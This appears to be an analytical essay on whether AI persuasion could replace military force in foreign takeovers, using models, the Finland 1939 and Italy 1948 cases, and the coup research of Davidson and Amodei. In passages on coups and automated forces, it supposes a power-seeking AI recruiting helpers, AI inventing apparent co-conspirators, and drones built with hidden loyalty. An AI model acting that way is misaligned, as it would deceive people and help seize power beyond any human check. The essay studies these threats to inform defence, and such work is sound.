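Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to the substitution view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that it may be possible to take over countries "with only AI surveillance and AI propaganda", and that there might be no clear moment at which the victim could threaten nuclear retaliation. He has in mind systems much more powerful than today's, which would know a person for years and could shape all his opinions. He considers this possibility too dangerous to ignore, but he does not predict that it will happen. His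 version also needs more than persuasion, since he expects a government to use surveillance to find pockets of disloyalty and stamp them out, which takes police or something like them.

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies more on persuasion, arguing that an AI seeking power could help several ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. It argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over nations, a better persuader could help someone else do it. The post acknowledges that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, but argues that an AI could also wait, or could unsettle a stable society itself. A foreign government could use the same method. But the post's examples are weak evidence for persuasion without force, because Napoleon was a general who took power with soldiers, and Lenin's followers seized Petrograd with armed workers,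 soldiers and sailors.

One result from the debating experiments supports the view that AI persuasion could replace force. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. A system that can do this in a quarter of an hour might do far more in several years of daily conversation. But nobody in the experiments was arguing the other side, and most of the average effect faded within months.

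Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, mostly support the reduction view. They call AI a "force multiplier" for irregular warfare, meaning covert and indirect methods of weakening an opponent. They think AI campaigns could attack the morale, cohesion and confidence in leaders that an army depends on. A campaign could succeed by making soldiers unsure whom to trust, or by delaying allies while officials check the facts, even if nobody believed a lie. In their conclusion, they go further and write that an adversary could make strategic gains "without firing a shot". But an army waiting at the border can also make gains without firing, and they give no example of a campaign that succeeded without such an army.

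Telley (2018), a US Army major, made a similar argument in *The Influence Machine* before modern chatbots existed. He imagined a system that would automatically write propaganda, choose its targets and distribute it. He thought that in a crisis it could make the difference between a prompt response and "crippling indecision". Such indecision would help an attacker who plans to move quickly. He noted that Russian-run Facebook accounts had produced more than 60 real protests in the United States. Those protests are better evidence than survey answers that online persuasion can lead people to act, although joining a legal protest is much safer than joining a mutiny.

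Telley compared such systems to the printing press. In 1523 Protestant reformers printed four times as many works in German as their Catholic opponents. But Martin Luther also had a prince to protect him, and Protestants and Catholics fought wars until 1648, so the comparison fits the view that persuasion reduces the need for force better than the view that it replaces force.

The view that little would change has fewer committed supporters. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects everyone involved in elections to have AI tools soon, making access roughly equal, but he also thinks AI may decide close contests. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a firmer version, which a friend put to its author in a debate. The friend said that power is mostly an efficient market. On this view, anyone who finds a new way to gain power soon faces competitors, and people notice strange events and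 push back. Kalla's finding that eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect also suggests that little would change.

There is also evidence that defenders can use AI openly. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 9 points even when they knew the AI would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. Replies about half as long also worked. The AI did much worse only when the researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. A government could therefore answer rumours under its own name, at least for people willing to talk to its chatbot.

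But facts do not always give the defender an advantage. In the debating study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Amodei thinks defence will require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. If he is right, competing messages protect a small state only while it has access to such AI and its citizens can still receive the state's replies.

### What AI could change in the yield-or-resist model

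The government in the earlier illustration initially values independence at 100 (V) and what it would keep after yielding at 40 (Y). It believes that it would have an even chance of holding out against an attack (p) and that the war itself would do 20 worth of harm. It yields once it puts the chance of an attack (t) above about 0.86. The table shows how that threshold would move if persuasion changed only one or two of these beliefs.

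| What persuasion changes | New value | Yields once t passes | With no threat (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.86 | Refuses |
| Faith in resistance | p falls to 0.2 | 0.6 | Refuses |
| Expectation of life after yielding | Y rises to 70 | 0.43 | Refuses |
| Both of these | p = 0.2, Y = 70 | 0.3 | Refuses |
| Value of independence | V falls to 60 | 0.4 | Refuses |
| Value of independence | V falls to 35 | No threat needed | Yields |

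Lowering a government's confidence in resistance can decide the outcome, but only if the government already faces a threat of attack. Suppose it puts the chance of attack at 0.7, and AI-written messages convince ministers that their soldiers will desert. If their estimate of p, the chance that resistance would succeed, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the value of refusing drops from 51 to 30 and they yield.

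AI could also persuade the government that an attack is coming, for example with forged videos or false reports from many apparent witnesses. The threshold stays at 0.86, but the government yields if its estimate of t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This comes close to replacing military force, because the attack could be imaginary. But the ministers would still be giving in because they believed an army would attack, and earlier bluffs worked best when some real force was nearby. The method could also backfire, because a government that expects an attack may mobilise, as Finland did in 1939. If mobilising raises p to 0.7, the government will refuse to yield however certain the attack looks.

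AI seems well suited to making surrender look tolerable, since it could promise each listener what he cares about most. It could tell a priest that his church would stay open and a farmer that he would keep his land. These promises run into Schelling's problem of assurance, because people must believe they will be kept. However well a chatbot words them, ministers can look at how the same power treated the last country that yielded. People can also compare what it told each of them.

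Only the last change in the table removes the need for a threat, and that change has to be very large. A campaign that cut V from 100 to 60 would be an astonishing success, but the government would still refuse unless it believed the chance of attack was above 0.4.

The substitution view therefore depends on a change of that size or on replacing the people who decide. The reduction view is compatible with all four changes but requires only the modest ones. If defenders' messages cancel out the attacker's, the four quantities stay roughly the same.

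### What better persuasion could have done in Finland in 1939

Suppose that in autumn 1939 Stalin had had a system that could hold a persuasive conversation in Finnish with every adult in Finland. It might have helped him most before the invasion, by convincing the sceptical Finnish cabinet that the Red Army really would come. Finland might then have given up the islands and the base at Hanko without a war. Persuasion would have won him those concessions, but it would have worked because the warning was true and hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were about to move.

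An AI system that talked to Finnish workers might also have stopped Stalin from misjudging them. It would have collected their answers, and Moscow would have learned from honest summaries that even many communists meant to defend the country. Stalin might then have asked for less or sent a larger army at the start. But he ignored sound military advice, so he might have ignored the summaries too.

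Once the war began, persuasion could have helped Kuusinen find the few Finns willing to act for him. An AI system could have put them in touch with each other and told them which railway bridge to sabotage. By early March 1940 the Finnish defences were near collapse, so even modest sabotage or desertion might have let the Red Army through before Stalin settled. The case for the reduction view is strongest here, because the Red Army was already close to winning and a small fall in Finland's strength could have mattered a lot.

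Persuading Finns to want Kuusinen's government would have been much harder. The system would have had to tell Helsinki workers that the Soviet Union was their friend while Soviet aircraft bombed their streets, and it could not have undone the purges. Even in March 1945, when Finland had lost a war and the Communist Party was legal, the communist-led alliance won less than a quarter of the vote. Even if a campaign had raised support to that level in 1939, it would not have removed the cabinet or disbanded the army.

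### What it could have done in Italy in 1948

Italy offered an easier test of whether persuasion could replace force, since the communist-led Front could have entered government by winning an election. It won 31 per cent of the vote and the Christian Democrats won 48.5. If the Front had talked to every voter just before polling day and moved ten in every hundred from the Christian Democrats to itself, it would have led by 41 per cent to 38.5, though without a majority. If it had reached only half the voters with the same success rate, the Christian Democrats would still have won by 43.5 to 36.

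These figures favor the Front because they assume that all the converted voters came from its main rival, that the effect lasted until they voted, and that the Christian Democrats had no AI system of their own. With American money and the Church behind them, the Christian Democrats would surely have had one. Persuasion would also have had to outweigh the effect on voters of the coup in Prague and of Marshall's threat to end American aid. A chatbot could have argued that the threat was blackmail, but it could not have replaced the grain Italy stood to lose.

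If the Front had won, it could still have demanded the interior ministry and filled the police with its own people, as the communists had done in Prague. Persuasion could then have led to control of armed men without a Soviet soldier in the country. Of the historical cases, Italy therefore offered the best chance for persuasion to replace military force.

However, holding office alone would have been a weak position, as the French communists found in 1947. An Italian Front government would have inherited Scelba's police and an army it could not count on to obey, and the United States might have intervened. To serve Moscow's purposes, the government would have had to survive its first months, and winning the election would not have guaranteed that.

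Persuading leaders to start a rising also would not guarantee that soldiers joined it. In the rising of July 1948, armed workers in Genoa needed little persuading, but the party's national leaders thought a rising would fail. An AI system might have convinced two of them, Secchia and Longo, that the army would join them. If the soldiers had then stayed loyal to the government, the rising would still have failed.

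### If soldiers can be persuaded

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that AI persuasion could replace military force, because a system that can persuade people can persuade soldiers and so doesn't need to start with any. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) makes this idea more plausible. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which he says argues that a military coup depends on creating a shared expectation that it will succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight each other and would rather be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, their claim of support starts to look true.

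Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army can succeed in this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government. Each of them may be unhappy about the coup but not know that their colleagues are too, and it is dangerous to ask. Sometimes the plotters gather the senior officers and tell them that everyone has agreed, and nobody protests. This makes a coup seem like a problem of persuasion, which AI might be good at solving.

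A private conversation with a chatbot cannot easily create a shared expectation that a coup will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer would gain 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and lose 9 by joining one that fails. He joins only if he puts the chance of success above 0.9. If a chatbot makes him care enough about the cause to value success at 3, he still has to put the chance above 0.75. His estimate depends on what he expects other officers to do, and their estimates depend partly on what they expect him to do.

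AI might also help a plotter invent colleagues who seem to have agreed already. In Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, participants had a text conversation with two AI agents, one trying to persuade and the other apparently listening. People changed their attitudes more when the listening agent accepted the argument, and less when it did not. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that even five fairly able people could achieve a lot if they all trusted the same AI go-between. But officers know their real colleagues and can phone them, and they also have to consider whether the go-between is run by their own security service.

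Detection gets worse as the plot grows. If each officer whom the system approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, then the chance that nobody reports is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

for 20 officers and less than 0.01 for 100. A system that chose its targets well, and sounded them out before it mentioned a plot, might cut the chance of a report to 1 per cent each. The plot would then escape reporting about 82 per cent of the time with 20 officers and 37 per cent with 100. So AI could make a small conspiracy considerably safer. On the other hand, an officer who changes his mind after talking to a chatbot can hand over the whole conversation as evidence, which he usually couldn't do after a whispered talk in a corridor.

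The plotters would then have to hold the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to more democratic rulers. A foreign sponsor also runs the risk that someone else will win over the officers it persuaded, who still have their guns. Without troops stationed in the country, the sponsor could do little about that, as Stalin found with Tito.

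If such a plot succeeded, the foreign power would have used persuasion to gain control of armed units inside the country, and those units would have backed the takeover with force. People who think persuasion can replace force could fairly reply that the foreign power had not needed its own army, and the distinction might matter little to the victims. It still matters for defence, because a government can protect itself by watching its chain of command even if it cannot stop people from talking to chatbots.

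### Automated forces

A coup is harder when soldiers might refuse orders, and replacing them with machines could remove that difficulty. Amodei fears that drone armies will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could use them without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson told AXRP that existing law might allow robots to simply follow the head of state's orders. He added that a plotter could succeed with only a tenth of them secretly loyal to him, if the rest did nothing in a confused crisis.

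This is the best reason to think that twentieth-century evidence understates what persuasion could do. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a plot, one that needs only two people goes unreported about 90 per cent of the time. An AI could spend months studying those two. The coordination problem also almost disappears, because drones do not have to guess what other drones will do. Davidson also thinks that AI could replace officials and workers like those who made the Ghanaian government's position impossible, which might make it easier to keep power after a coup.

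Plotters with automated armies would still need force, however, in the form of enough drones to defeat or frighten everyone else. Automation could also favour people who never persuade anybody, such as hackers or a manufacturer that builds a hidden loyalty into the drones. A small state that bought its automated army from a stronger one would have to worry most about the supplier.

Governments can also decide how many people control such weapons. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee them. If a drone army could act only when several officials in separate institutions agreed, plotters would again have to persuade a larger group, some of whom would probably reveal the plot. Amodei described the drones in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous, so for now most armies depend on people who can refuse orders.

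### Observations that would separate the positions

The three positions make different predictions, although some would take years to check.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A country passes under foreign control, and records from the time show no troops, armed faction or fear of attack | AI repeatedly changes opinions but cannot get people to take serious risks |
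| Reduction | Powers with AI campaigns succeed with smaller armies or in less time than before | Campaigns work as well without a threat as with one, or add nothing to it |
| Little net change | Effects largely cancel when both sides use AI, and foreign interference succeeds about as often as before | One side keeps a lasting advantage although the other can reply |

Researchers could test part of this without waiting for a takeover. They could give retired officials and officers an imaginary crisis, vary the chance of an attack and the messages they receive, and ask whether they would yield. According to the model, a message that the army is useless should change many decisions when an attack looks likely and almost none when it looks impossible. If it changed as many in both cases, the model would be missing something important, such as despair that leads people to give up even when they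 are safe. The results would be only a rough guide because the participants would know the threat wasn't real.

Experiments on risky action would be better evidence of whether AI persuasion could replace force, but they are hard to run ethically. Researchers cannot ask serving soldiers to mutiny. They could test whether an AI can persuade members of an organisation to break a minor rule together when each risks being caught, and whether they would do it again a month later. They could also test the view that opposing messages cancel out by adding a second AI that argues for obeying the rule.

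Real cases will be difficult to interpret because successful persuasion can look like ordinary politics. Voters who elect a party that favours a foreign power may have been manipulated, or may simply agree with it. If, as Amodei warns, there might be no clear moment of takeover, an absence of known cases would prove little. The best evidence may come after a persuasion campaign stops. A government that depended on constant persuasion should then start to lose supporters, while one whose supporters chose it for their own reasons should keep most of them.
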